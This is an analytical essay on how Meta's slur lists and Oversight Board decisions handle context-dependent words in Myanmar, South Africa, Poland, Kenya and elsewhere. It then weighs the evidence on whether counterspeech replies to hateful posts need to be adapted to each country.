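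Several everyday Burmese words contain the same characters as the slur "kalar". Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* lists the words for chair ("kalar htaing"), split pea ("kalar pae"), camel and curtain. Facebook barred one man after he joked about eating bean soup in a chair, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*.

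The filter also removed posts that criticised the nationalists. When the writer Aung Kaung Myat told his friends that the word was banned, Facebook deleted his post and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. Other users began writing about chairs and split peas to test the filter. About 1,400 people expressed interest in a protest called "We own Kalar". Its organisers complained that Facebook was punishing everyday words while fake accounts kept spreading abuse.

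One user suggested that the software should check the neighbouring syllables, so that it would read "kalar" followed by "htaing" as "chair". This would have worked for posts about chairs and peas, but not for a post that asked whether doctors cure people. In Burmese, the word for "cure" followed by a question particle looks almost exactly like the slur, and readers can tell them apart only from the rest of the sentence.

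Allan wrote the following month that Facebook's policy was to remove "kalar" only when someone used it to attack a person or group. He admitted that the company had struggled to apply this policy but said it had since got it right. The policy was reasonable, but the filter couldn't apply it. EFF disputed Allan's claim and reported that Facebook still often removed posts containing the word regardless of context.

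Allan also describes two words that became more hostile because of a war. Ukrainians had long called Russians "moskal" (Muscovite), and Russians had called Ukrainians "khokhol" (topknot). After fighting began in 2014, people in each country reported the other side's word as hate speech. Facebook agreed with both sides and removed the two words, which was unpopular in both countries at first.

### A South African slur

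In May 2021 a Facebook user in South Africa posted an English text arguing that Black people there had become poorer since apartheid ended in 1994. He mocked Black South Africans who think living among white people makes them "deputy-white", and called them, in Afrikaans, "good" followed by the country's worst slur for Black people. Facebook removed the post after about a day, and the Oversight Board upheld the removal.

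Nobody disputed that the word was a slur in South Africa. The Board compared it with an earlier case from India, where the related word "kafir", spelled with one "f", meant unbelievers. Facebook had not treated the Indian word as a slur, and the Board had ordered it to restore that post. A worldwide ban on every spelling would have wrongly covered the Indian post. But the list that applied to South Africa was for the whole "Sub-Saharan market", which includes dozens of countries where the word has a different history or hardly any.

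The disagreement was about the speaker's identity. The user's profile picture showed a Black person, and he said he wanted members of a certain group to examine their own attitudes. A few Board members thought the exception for people who use a slur about themselves should apply. Most disagreed because the post said "you" throughout, which separated its writer from the people he was criticising. Facebook said it should not guess its users' race, and the Board agreed that collecting such data would threaten users' privacy.

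Facebook had recently consulted outsiders about the exception for reclaimed slurs. It spoke to 30 experts or organisations from the Middle East, 16 from Europe, seven from North America and six from Latin America, but only two from Africa and one from Asia and the Pacific.

### Reclaimed words in Arabic

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted pictures of words used to insult effeminate men, among them "zamel" and "tante". The caption, in Arabic and English, said the writer did not condone these words and wanted to reclaim their power, a use that Meta's rules allow.

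Five moderators fluent in Arabic reviewed the post. One left it up, one removed it, one restored it after an appeal, one removed it again, and one upheld that removal. Three of the five got it wrong, even though the caption stated the writer's intention. The Oversight Board learned that Meta eventually restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the case. Nobody could say why the moderators had erred, because Meta doesn't ask them to record their reasons. Meta also gave them their detailed instructions only in English.

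After the Board took up the case, Meta reviewed "zamel" and removed it from its general Arabic list, but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, the western part of North Africa. Market lists are meant to work this way, since a word can be a common insult in Morocco and rare in Iraq. The change wouldn't have helped this writer much, because Meta had sent the post to both markets and the moderators' mistake was to overlook how the writer was using the word.

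Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, four reviewers judged a post containing a Burmese profanity about China to be hate speech. The writer said he had wanted to stop "the brutal military regime", and the Oversight Board overruled the reviewers.

### "Murzyn" in Poland

"Murzyn" is a traditional Polish word for a Black person. Before the European elections of June 2024, the far-right alliance Confederation published a cartoon on Facebook in which Prime Minister Donald Tusk looks into the peephole of a door while a Black man walks up behind him. In the text, Tusk asks whether the person inside voted for his party and says he has brought "the murzyn from the immigration pact", meaning the EU's new migration agreement. About 170,000 people saw the post and ten reported it, but Meta left it up.

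Meta had considered the word in 2023 and decided not to list it. It thought the word had historically been neutral, though people could use it with contempt. It also thought a ban would catch innocent posts, because the word resembled others such as "murzynek", the name of a popular Polish chocolate cake. This was a sensible worry, given that the Burmese ban had caught posts about chairs.

A majority of the Oversight Board called the Polish word a slur in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) and told Meta to remove the post. The Polish Language Council had said in 2020 that the word was archaic and pejorative, and had advised people not to use it in public. The main dictionaries now mark it as offensive. It once also meant a slave, and it appears in proverbs that present Black people as inferior or dirty. The majority gave particular weight to the views of Black people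 in Poland, who had campaigned against the word.

A minority of the Board accepted that the word might be offensive but didn't think this justified a ban. They wanted evidence that people had used it, and still used it, as an integral part of discrimination or violence. They were also reluctant to let a company remove a party's message just before an election. Some Polish speakers still consider the word neutral, and someone who learned it as the ordinary word fifty years ago may mean no harm by it. The Board's majority replied, in effect, that current usage matters more than past usage, and that the party had chosen the word deliberately.

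The Board recommended adding "murzyn" to the Polish list, and Meta began a formal review. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta announced that, as a compromise, it would treat "murzyn" as a proxy term, meaning a name for a protected group. An attack on "murzyni" now counts as an attack on Black people and breaks the rules, but using the word alone does not. Meta marked the recommendation as partly implemented and closed the matter.

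This compromise protects the pensioner who means no harm and mentions of the cake. But it probably wouldn't let Meta remove a new cartoon like Confederation's. The Board's majority noted that the post would have been allowed without the slur, so if the word is treated only as a name, nothing else in the cartoon breaks Meta's rules.

The same decision dealt with a German post that contained no slur but said Germany needed no more "gang rape specialists", referring to immigrants. Meta forbids calling most members of a group sexual predators but allows saying it of some, and it allows posts where the meaning is unclear. The majority thought the post clearly meant immigrants in general, while a minority and Meta disagreed. No word list could have settled this, because it depended on how much of the group the post accused, which is one of the things Damo and colleagues' labels describe.

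### "Tugeges" in Kenya

"Tugeges" comes from a verb meaning to stare in puzzlement in Kikuyu, the language of Kenya's largest ethnic group. During the 2022 elections, people used it for Kikuyu voters who they thought hadn't considered the consequences of their vote. Meta added it to the slur list for its "Swahili markets" in January 2024, defining it as "retarded Kikuyu".

In early 2025 the former deputy president, Rigathi Gachagua, who is Kikuyu, backed Raila Odinga, a Luo, for a post at the African Union. A Facebook user commented that Gachagua's explanation was meant for "tugeges". Meta's software removed the comment and put a strike on the account, and a human moderator rejected the user's appeal.

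The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, published in December 2025, overturned Meta's removal of the comment. Experts told the Board that the word had come to mean anyone who follows a politician blindly, whatever their ethnic group, and that other Kenyan languages have similar words. Meta had already reviewed the word after the Board asked about it in June 2025, and took it off its slur list in July. The comment was back online about five months after its writer posted it.

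The Board doubted that the word belonged on the list even in January 2024, when Meta added it. If the Board was right, the entry was already out of date. A word can spread in one election campaign and change its meaning before the next, while the company is still collecting examples. That year's audit didn't catch the mistake because it began only after the Board's questions had led Meta to remove the word.

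Meta had reasons for caution. Ethnic hate speech helped cause the violence that killed about 1,200 people after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007. The state commission for national cohesion said in 2023 that it had no plans to ban "tugeges", but in June 2024 it called the word hurtful and dehumanising and warned people not to use it about political opponents.

The Polish and Kenyan decisions are somewhat inconsistent in whose views they relied on. In the Polish case, the majority relied heavily on the people the word describes. In the Kenyan case, the Board relied mainly on experts and on organisations concerned with free expression and technology, and said little about how Kikuyus hear the word. Many Kikuyus may not mind it, but finding out would require asking them.

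### Slur cases in 2026

Meta is still making the mistake it made with the Arabic post. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that the company had removed for slurs and restored after the Board asked about them:

| Where | What the post contained |
|---|---|
| Greece | a drag queen using a Greek slur for gay men about themselves |
| Germany | a Turkish-speaking gay man in Berlin using a Turkish slur about himself |
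| Ecuador | a friendly or proud use of "cholo", historically an insult for poorer indigenous and mixed-race people |
| United States | a rap battle in which a white rapper called himself a "cracker" |
| India | the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary |

"Chamar" is a caste name that others have long used as a slur against Dalits. It is also the man's name, so a video honouring him could hardly avoid it. As with the Ecuadorian in Madrid, knowing the writer's country doesn't explain the word in the post from Berlin.

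The Advocate reported a similar case from Brazil, where Meta removed and later restored a post containing "sapatão", a slur that many lesbians there have reclaimed. The Board complained of "repeated errors" in applying the exception for reclaimed slurs.

Other hateful posts contain no words. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* says that the company trains its classifiers on hateful uses of emojis in several languages. Banning the monkey emoji outright would make even less sense than banning the Burmese word for a chair, because the emoji is harmless under a photo from a zoo.

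The Board chooses cases because they are difficult or because something went wrong, so its cases can't show how often the lists fail. Meta could publish its error rates for each language or region, as the Board has asked. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta said it was still working on a new way to measure accuracy. It had also begun asking partner organisations in high-risk countries which words to add to the lists, and planned to consult them about contested words.

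### Less automation since January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely less on software to find hate speech, which it now calls hateful conduct. It classed most hate speech as a "less severe" violation and said it would wait for users to report such posts, while using its software mainly to find illegal and very serious content. Meta kept its ban on slurs but loosened some other rules. Users may now write, for example, that most migrants are thieves.

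Countries in crisis are an exception, and software there still finds and removes hate speech without waiting for a report. Meta also kept automatic removal running in Kenya because of the elections due in 2027, which is why the "tugeges" comment was removed without anyone reporting it. The exception makes sense because hate speech is most dangerous in such places, but it also means that software removes words with the least human checking in the countries where political vocabulary is most volatile.

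Removals have fallen steeply. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) compares Meta's worldwide figures for two half-years. Facebook removed 12.2 million posts for hateful conduct in the second half of 2024 and 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. The share that Meta found by itself fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%. The number of removals that followed a user's report is

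total removals × (1 − share found by Meta),

which gives about 0.6 million in the earlier period and between 0.65 and 0.85 million in the later one. Removals after user reports therefore rose by at most a quarter of a million, while those by Meta's own detection fell by nearly ten million. Users did not fill the gap. Some of the ten million would have been mistakes like the ones above, and the figures don't show how many.

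The organisation also tested moderation in Myanmar. From August 2025 to July 2026, its researchers collected 232 Facebook posts that they judged serious enough to justify restriction under international human rights law. More than half attacked the Rohingya. Three quarters contained slurs or mocked a group's identity, and only about 1% called for imminent violence.

The researchers waited a month, and by then 132 posts (57%) had disappeared. They reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar, and Facebook removed three. They appealed against every rejection, and Facebook removed 13 more. This left 84 posts (36%) online. Many rejections arrived after exactly 96 or 120 hours, and most appeal rejections after exactly 156 hours. The researchers suspect that reports may be expiring unread in a queue, though they can't prove it.

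At the end, 32% of posts with slurs or mockery were still online, about the same share as for other posts. If a list of Burmese slurs had led to many of the removals, we might expect these posts to disappear more often than others. But the category also includes mockery, much of which may have contained no listed word.

The study can't show that the change of policy in January 2025 caused these results. It has no comparable figures from before, the posts weren't a random sample, and people may have deleted some of the 132 themselves. Myanmar is also in a civil war, so Meta's exception for crises may well apply there. The researchers looked only for hateful posts, so their figures don't show whether Meta still removes harmless posts about chairs.

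Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company has begun to use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. These should help with harmless posts about chairs and split peas, which a current language model can easily tell from insults. The model will have more trouble with "tugeges", because Kenyans themselves disagree about what the word implies.

### If the system replied instead of deleting

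Most of these errors would do less harm to free speech if the software replied to posts instead of removing them. The man with the bean soup would have kept his post and his account. The Kenyan commenter could have argued back straight away instead of waiting five months.

However, a reply is more public than a deletion. When Facebook removed the joke about soup, the man's friends didn't see it. A counterspeech program would have posted a reply, visible to them all, saying that his words were hurtful to Muslims. People would laugh the first time, but after a few hundred such replies they would probably stop reading the program's messages, including the ones to actual racists.

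The error is more serious with reclaimed words. The writer of the Arabic post said that homophobic trolls had been mass-reporting the account and leaving abuse. A reply explaining that such words are offensive to gay men would have insulted someone who had just described being abused with one of them. It might also have drawn more attention to the account, in a region where being openly gay can be dangerous. Deletion silenced the writer, which is arguably worse, but a reply could also have done serious harm.

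Replying to "tugeges" may do the most damage. Many readers would have taken the comment as a jibe about gullible voters. A program using Meta's definition would have answered that it is wrong to call Kikuyus stupid, introducing an ethnic insult into a conversation that perhaps didn't contain one. It would be reckless to do this thousands of times before a Kenyan election.

Replies suit contested words better than removal does. Meta had to decide whether "murzyn" was a slur, because a post either stays up or comes down. A reply can say that many Black people in Poland object to the word, that the Language Council advises against it, and that "czarnoskóry" (dark-skinned) is an alternative. Someone who grew up with the word can learn from this without losing a post. Replying also partly meets the objection of the Board's minority, who wanted Meta to consider milder measures than removal. It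 wouldn't do much about Confederation, which knew what it was saying. A useful reply to the cartoon would also have to address the claim about immigration.

Missing a slur causes an extra problem for a system that writes replies. If "murzyn" is missing from the list, a deletion system just leaves the post up, but a reply system that treats the word as neutral might tell the party's supporters that "murzyni" are welcome in Poland. It would then be using the slur in a reply meant to defend the people who object to it.

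A list made for deleting posts is therefore not enough for replying to them, even when every word on it belongs there. A list for replying would also need to record what each word means in each country, its innocent meanings, who has reclaimed it, who still objects, and when someone last checked. Even then, the Arabic case suggests that the list should only pick out posts for a person or a capable model to read in full, and that the default should be not to reply when the meaning is unclear. Meta's reviewers, by contrast, tend to remove unclear posts.

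A private message might avoid some of the embarrassment. In 2023 Meta tried warning users that a post might break its rules and letting them delete it before the company acted. Over 12 weeks, users deleted the post more than 20% of the time, according to the Oversight Board. Since 2025 people have also been able to cancel a first strike by completing a short course on the rules. Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) reports that over 80% of those who started the course finished it. But these users had a penalty to avoid, and a charity's counterspeech program can't threaten anyone with a strike, so the figures are weak evidence that an explanation alone would change anyone's choice of words.

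## How does a reply written for one country fail in another?

A system can understand a message perfectly well and still write a reply that belongs in another country. Written out in full, the argument for localising replies is:

1. A reply works by answering what a hateful message implies.
2. What a message implies depends on where people write and read it.
3. What persuades readers also depends on where they live.
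4. So one reply will not serve everywhere.

### How much of the argument has evidence behind it?

Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, studied whether people prefer replies that deal with the implied stereotype. They chose ten groups that people often attack online, took a common stereotype about each, and wrote six replies to every stereotype. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a hateful post with its implied stereotype and picked the two replies they found most convincing. For "women are shallow", the choices were roughly these:

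| Strategy | Reply | Local knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Other groups | many men are shallow too | little |
| Other qualities | many women are intelligent and profound | little |
| Counterexamples | think of women philosophers, scientists and writers | some, if the reply names people |
| External causes | a history of sexism produced this stereotype | the history of the place |
| Broadening | every group includes all sorts of people | none |
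| Denouncing | this is a hurtful generalisation | none |

Participants most often chose broadening as the most convincing reply, and least often chose denouncing. When their first and second choices were counted together, the most popular strategies were other qualities, broadening, counterexamples and external causes.

This supports the idea that a reply should argue with the stereotype instead of just condemning it. But broadening hardly engages with the particular stereotype, since "every group includes all sorts of people" also answers the claim that Muslims are terrorists. Damo and colleagues likewise found that giving the model the implied statement improved its replies little. The participants also judged what convinced them, which may differ from what would convince the person who wrote the post.

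There is much better evidence that what a message implies depends on place. Examples include the meme about New Year in Cologne and the different stereotypes that people recognise in Portugal and Brazil. However, people within one country also disagree a great deal.

The claim that a reply's persuasiveness depends on the country is mostly an assumption. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of earlier research, concluded that the effects of counterspeech vary with the speaker, the target group, the strategy and how researchers measure success. Its conclusion doesn't list country as a factor. Country could still matter, because the same speaker may have a different standing in each one, but showing this would take experiments in several countries.

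Broadening might work reasonably well in most places, so the conclusion that one reply won't serve everywhere goes too far. It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that someone should check a reply before using it in another country if it mentions a particular stereotype, fact, law, authority or shared identity.

### Six ways to go wrong

The system can fail before it writes anything, when it selects an innocent message to answer. For instance, it may lecture an Ecuadorian about sexism because he told a friend to go and "fregar". Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity warn that such misunderstandings can make a conflict worse.

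Or the system may miss a hateful message, such as the Cologne caption, and do nothing. This failure is harder to notice because a local editor who reviews the drafts will probably catch a lecture about "fregar" but never sees the messages that the system failed to flag.

A system may also recognise that a message is hostile but rebut the wrong stereotype. Suppose a Dutch user writes that he doesn't want Mexicans in his street, and a system trained on American data replies that Mexicans are hard-working, not lazy. Few Dutch readers associated Mexicans with laziness before, but some will after reading the reply. The risk is greatest when a reply states the stereotype before rejecting it, although doing so normally helps readers understand what is being disputed.

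The fourth failure is to cite another country's facts or laws. Bonaldi and colleagues quote a reply to the claim that Muslim migrants carried out 11,000 of 13,000 knife attacks in London. According to the reply, the claim is baseless because the authorities hold no information on offenders' religion or nationality. The same argument would be wrong in Germany, where police statistics include suspects' nationality, and it would become outdated in London if the British police began recording this.

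A reply may also fail because it appeals to an authority or identity that its readers reject. Quoting the European Commission against anti-Muslim prejudice could backfire with Czech readers who follow populists hostile to both Muslims and the EU. "I'm a Catholic from this town too" is a friendly opening in much of Italy, but in Northern Ireland it places the speaker on one side of an old conflict. The claim is also false if a program posts it automatically, so a Catholic from the town would have to post it.

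Finally, the language or tone may be foreign. A Spaniard can tell someone to read more by writing "coge un libro", which means "pick up a book". In Mexico and Argentina, "coger" is a vulgar word for having sex, so the advice would mainly produce jokes. Even milder differences, such as Spain's "vosotros" for "you", show Latin Americans that the writer is from elsewhere. According to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, readers may react badly to a reply that seems machine-made, especially if they feel deceived or dismissed. A foreign-sounding reply to a local quarrel may also seem machine-made, though this is a guess.

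### "Muslims are taking over" in Britain and France

Hostile posts in both Britain and France claim that Muslims are "taking over", implying roughly that they are seizing control of the country. Part of this claim concerns numbers, and people in both countries are very wrong about how many Muslims live there.

In autumn 2016 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 40 countries and territories, including about 1,000 each in Britain and France, how many out of every 100 people in their country were Muslim. *Perceptions are not reality* (2016) reports an average guess of 15 in Britain and 31 in France, and gives the actual figures as 4.8 and 7.5.

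Some of this error arises because people tend to overestimate any small share and underestimate any large one. In Ipsos' *Perils of Perception 2016* (2016), Brazilians guessed that 12% of their population was Muslim when the real share was below 0.1%, while Turks guessed 81% when it was 98%. But France's error of about 24 percentage points was the largest of all. Bobby Duffy of Ipsos also pointed to media coverage and to people's tendency to overestimate what worries them.

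The "real" 7.5% for France was itself several years old. DW's *Number of Muslims in Germany overestimated* (2016) traces it to research from 2010 by the Pew Research Center, an American institute. This hardly affects the comparison, but anyone who writes a reply today needs newer figures:

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess in 2016 | 15% | 31% |
| Figure that Ipsos gave as real | 4.8% | 7.5% |
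| Average guess in 2016 for 2020 | 22% | 40% |
| Pew's projection for 2020 | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Latest official figure | 6.5% in England and Wales (2021), 2.2% in Scotland (2022) | 10% of people aged 18 to 59 (2019–20) |
| Source of the official figure | census | survey |

The Office for National Statistics's *Religion, England and Wales* (2022) reports that 3.9 million people described themselves as Muslim in the 2021 census, or 6.5% of the population, up from 4.9% in 2011. The religion question was voluntary, but only 6% of people left it blank. Even if all of them had been Muslim, the share would have been 12.5%, still below the average guess of 15%. Scotland has its own census, and the share there was 2.2%, according to National Records of Scotland's *Scotland's Census 2022*. More than nine in ten Britons live in England and Wales, so the share for Britain as a whole is about 6%.

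French law restricts the gathering of statistics on religion or ethnicity but does not ban it, so Laurent overstates the case in writing that the law prevents anyone from doing it. According to Vie publique's *Faut-il élaborer des statistiques ethniques*, a government explainer, a 1978 law prohibits the processing of personal data that reveal someone's religious beliefs or ethnic origin. The law makes exceptions, including one for research and statistics. In 2007 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, ruled out adding race or religion to administrative records. *Ethnic-based statistics*, by the national statistics office Insee, explains that official surveys may still include questions about people's origins and their "feeling of belonging". For these surveys, statisticians must consult a supervisory body, declare the survey to the data protection authority and, where necessary,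 get its permission.

The French census last included a question on religion in 1872, except in Alsace, where the question remained until 1962. The best official source is a large survey called Trajectories and Origins, which Insee runs with Ined, the national institute for demographic research. Participants are told that they may skip the questions on religion, and only 1% declined to say whether they had one. Insee's *Religious diversity in France* (2023) reports that 10% of people aged 18 to 59 in metropolitan France, which excludes the overseas territories, said they were Muslim in 2019–20. Another 29% were Catholic and 51% had no religion. The survey leaves out children and people over 59, so the 10% is not a share of the whole population, and it doesn't show a sudden jump from Pew's 8.3%, which covers different ages.

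The lack of a census figure helps people exaggerate the number of Muslims in France. Laurent reports an estimate of 5.7 million at the end of 2017, while some far-right groups spoke of 20 million. That would be 30% of a population of about 67 million, almost exactly the average guess in the Ipsos survey. The match may be a coincidence, but the exaggerated number would have sounded normal to many French people.

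### A reply for each country

A British reply could be:

> The census asks about religion. In 2021 about 1 person in 15 in England and Wales was Muslim, up from 1 in 20 in 2011. Nobody is taking over, and Muslims have the same rights here as everyone else.

A French one, given here in English, could be:

> The census doesn't cover religion, but a big Insee survey does. In 2019–20, 10% of adults under 60 said they were Muslim and 51% said they had no religion. Nobody is taking over. The 1905 law protects a Muslim's freedom of worship just as it protects yours.

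Nobody has tested either reply. Neither denies that the number of Muslims has grown, because it has, and a reader who knows this would stop trusting a reply that denied it. In France, the Muslim share of people aged 18 to 49 rose from 8% to 11% in about eleven years.

Each reply also ends with a point about rights. At the pace of the last decade, Muslims would need about 270 years to become a majority in England and Wales, but a reply that gave only this figure would imply that a Muslim majority would be a danger if it were closer. Bonaldi and colleagues also cite research in which correcting misinformation by itself wasn't enough and could even lead to more violence.

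The French reply relies on Insee because private polls about Muslims are controversial in France. In November 2025 the polling company Ifop reported a sharp rise in religious observance and in sympathy for Islamism among French Muslims. Muslim organisations filed legal complaints against Ifop, and Ifop filed complaints against two members of parliament. Frégosi, Tiberj and Simon (2025), in *Musulmans de France, religiosité, islamisme*, objected that Ifop had asked people whether they felt close to movements such as the Muslim Brotherhood without checking that they knew what those movements were. Ifop defended its methods. Tiberj and Simon have a stake in the dispute because they analyse the official survey. A counterspeech writer would do well to stay out of this argument.

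### What breaks when the replies change places

If someone only translates the British reply into French, it is true but irrelevant, because it is about England and Wales. The result is worse if a program also replaces "England and Wales" with "France", because the reply then states that the French census found 1 person in 15 to be Muslim. There is no such census result, and the number is lower than every recent French estimate mentioned above. Anyone who remembers filling in the census form can spot the error, and people who already believe that officials hide the true number of Muslims would catch an opponent inventing an official figure.

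The French reply fails differently in Britain. Its first sentence is false there because British censuses do ask about religion. Its 10% figure would overstate the Muslim share of the population in England and Wales by about half. The 1905 law does not apply in Britain.

A single word can also make a reply fail in another country. Laurent reports that a 2019 French bill on online hate originally used the word "Islamophobia". Lawmakers changed it to "anti-Muslim hatred" because they feared people would read the original wording as a ban on criticising Islam. A reply written for Britain that calls a post Islamophobic could therefore start an argument in France about free speech rather than about Muslims. The word is controversial in Britain too, though less so.

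A reply written for the right country may still fail in parts of it. In the London borough of Tower Hamlets, 39.9% of residents are Muslim. Someone there who complains about a takeover may be thinking of their own street, and a national average of 6.5% won't persuade them. The sentence about equal rights still applies, so a reply for Tower Hamlets should probably begin with it.

### Would a plain denunciation be safer?

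A reply such as "This is prejudice, and it has no place here" contains no figures that could be wrong. Some developers have chosen to avoid that risk. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) describes a writing assistant whose instructions let the model question a factual claim but forbid it to introduce new facts or statistics. In reply to "Muslims are taking over", it could ask where the commenter got that idea, but it couldn't cite census figures. The rule is reasonable for a tool that helps a person write, because the person can look up the figures and add them.

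A denunciation is not safe everywhere, because it is as wrong as any other rebuke when the message was innocent, and it does nothing about the hateful messages that the system misses. It also seems weak, since participants in the study by Mun and colleagues seldom chose it as the most convincing reply. Broadening is a better argument for generic replies, because it needs no local knowledge either and was the most popular first choice. But nobody picked it for a stereotype about feminists, perhaps because being a feminist is a choice, so people expect feminists to have something in common.

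*Contextualized Counterspeech* compares generic and tailored replies more directly. The researchers used Llama 2, by now a very old model, to answer 128 toxic comments from American political forums on Reddit. They tried 36 set-ups, varying how they trained the model and what information they gave it, such as the preceding messages or the user's earlier posts. Crowdworkers rated replies from seven of the set-ups, including a generic one. A simple prompt with the conversation and the user's history produced replies that seemed more suitable and persuasive than the generic ones, but several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. In a field experiment that the paper discusses, generic warnings reduced hate, while tailored replies backfired.

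All the forums were about American politics, so these ratings can't show whether fitting a reply to a country helps, but they show that extra context can make a reply worse. A system that localises badly, for example by inventing a French census result, may do more harm than one that doesn't localise at all.

A cautious system could therefore use local facts when it has checked them and fall back on broadening when it hasn't. But a French reader who saw only "every group includes all sorts of people" or "this is prejudice" would not learn that far less than a third of the country is Muslim.

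### Does localising mean giving in to local prejudice?

If replies should suit local norms, a system might defend gay people firmly in one country and weakly in another. In the same Ipsos survey, 5% of people in the Netherlands found homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 93% in Indonesia. The Dutch thought that 36% of their compatriots disapproved, so a Dutch reply to a homophobic post could truthfully tell the writer that far fewer people agree with him than he probably thinks. In Indonesia, an appeal to public opinion would support the writer. A system trained to win local approval might learn to say nothing there, or even to agree with him.

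This objection is serious, but it applies only to adaptation that changes the principle a reply defends. Each reply contains facts, such as figures and laws, and has a manner, which includes its language variety, tone and speaker. It also defends a principle, in this case that nobody should face abuse for belonging to a group. Localisation as defined here changes only the facts and the manner. An Indonesian reply would have to drop the argument from majority opinion and might appeal to compassion or family loyalty, but it would still say that gay people should be left in peace. Similarly, the British reply above mentions equal rights and the French one mentions the law of 1905, but both say that Muslims may live and worship like anyone else.

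The choice of facts can change the principle behind a reply. According to Insee, 26% of Muslim women aged 18 to 49 in France wear a headscarf. A French reply could accurately say that most Muslim women don't wear one, which would reassure some readers, but only by accepting that headscarves are a problem. It would also abandon the women who do wear them. The list of groups that a system protects can also change the principle. If developers leave gay people out of the local version because local law doesn't protect them, they have changed what the system defends, even if they call this a cultural adjustment.

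Censorship is a harder problem because a government can punish people for stating the principle at all. It may also publish prejudice, as Hungary's did in 2017, so developers can't treat official statements as reliable local facts. Where publicly defending gay people could endanger the target or the person replying, a charity may reasonably decide not to reply, or to contact the target privately. Leaving the hateful post unanswered is a loss, but it is better than posting a reply that tells the target to be more discreet, however fluent the local language.

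## Do replies that work in one country work in another?

Since 2015, researchers have replied to thousands of hateful posts on Twitter (now X) and recorded what happened next. These experiments can show whether counterspeech changes behaviour, which ratings of how convincing a reply sounds can't do. But most covered a single country or language, so comparing countries usually means comparing studies that also differ in many other ways.

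### Who objects

In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) identified 242 white men on Twitter who often tweeted offensively and had directed the n-word at another user. He left 51 of them alone as a control group and sent the others the same reply, reminding them that such language hurts real people. The account that replied had a name and cartoon picture suggesting either a white man or a Black man. It had either 10 followers at most or just over 500, which Munger had bought.

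Only the white man with 500 followers made a clear difference. In the week after his reply, the men he had rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. Over a month the difference was 0.11 a day, and after two months there was no significant effect. Munger estimates that these 50 men posted the word 186 fewer times in the first month.

One reply backfired among men who showed their real name or face. Those rebuked by a Black man with few followers used the slur more often afterwards. But this group had only 84 men, about 17 for each version of the experiment, so the result could easily be a fluke.

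The experiment shows that the same words can have different effects depending on who seems to say them. Munger chose both the slur and the identities of the accounts with American race relations in mind. A white man has no special standing with someone in Riyadh who is insulting Shia Muslims, so a similar test there would need accounts with other identities.

For *#No2Sectarianism*, Siegel and Badaan (2020) ran such a test in February 2018 on 957 Twitter users from across the Arab world. All had used anti-Shia slurs, such as one accusing Shia of rejecting true Islam and one linking them to the Safavids, a dynasty that once ruled Persia. Some users got no reply. Others got a plain objection, an appeal to the Arab identity they shared with Shia, or an appeal to their shared religion. Half of the appeals came with an endorsement from elite figures.

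Only the religious appeal with an endorsement significantly reduced the number of anti-Shia tweets. The same appeal without the endorsement did not, and neither did the appeal to Arab identity, with or without an endorsement. Compared with the control group, users who received the endorsed religious appeal posted about 0.9 fewer anti-Shia tweets on the first day, 1.6 fewer in the rest of the first week, 2.8 fewer in the second week and 6.4 fewer in the last period measured, which ended a month after the reply.

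These averages depend heavily on a few very active users. The mean was 10.6 anti-Shia tweets in the month before the experiment, but half the users had posted three or fewer. The share of each user's tweets that were anti-Shia is less sensitive to these very active users, and it also fell, by about 12 percentage points.

Siegel and Badaan also surveyed 500 adults in Lebanon, who read one of the appeals and then rated sectarian tweets. The endorsed religious appeal lowered the ratings by 1.1 points from an average of 4.4, though it didn't make people significantly less willing to share the tweets. The unendorsed appeal to national identity raised the ratings by 0.8 points. A foreign developer might well have chosen national identity as the safest appeal because Lebanese people of different religions share it.

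### The same replies in the Gulf and in war zones

The Arab Twitter experiment also comes closest to answering this question directly, because users in several countries received the same replies. About 630 of the users lived in the Gulf states and 187 in Yemen, Syria or Iraq. The replies came from a fictional man, Mohammed Ahmed, whose profile suggested that he was from the Gulf, so he was a fellow citizen or neighbour to the first group and a foreigner to the second.

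The endorsed religious appeal had a significant effect in every period in the Gulf, but no significant effect in the three countries at war. Siegel and Badaan suggest that criticism on Twitter may not be enough to stop hate speech by people who live with sectarian violence, though they add that the sample from those countries may have been too small.

The second explanation fits the numbers better. In the last period, the estimated reduction was 6.7 tweets in the Gulf and 6.2 in the war zones, which is almost the same. The smaller sample made the second estimate much less certain, with a standard error of 4.1 compared with 2.4. The difference between the two effects is thus 0.6 tweets, with a standard error of

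√(2.4² + 4.1²) ≈ 4.8.

The reply may have worked equally well in Saudi Arabia and Yemen, or much better in either one. Even a clear difference would have had several possible explanations, because the two countries differ in much more than their distance from Mohammed Ahmed.

### Empathy, in English

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, kept the speaker constant and varied the message. The accounts they replied from gave no hint of gender, ethnicity or nationality. They compared four groups, totalling 1,350 users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets. One group got no reply, and the other three got replies in English. The second group's reply said that such language hurts the people it describes, the third's said that friends and family could see the tweet, and the fourth's was a funny animal picture with a message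 to stop tweeting.

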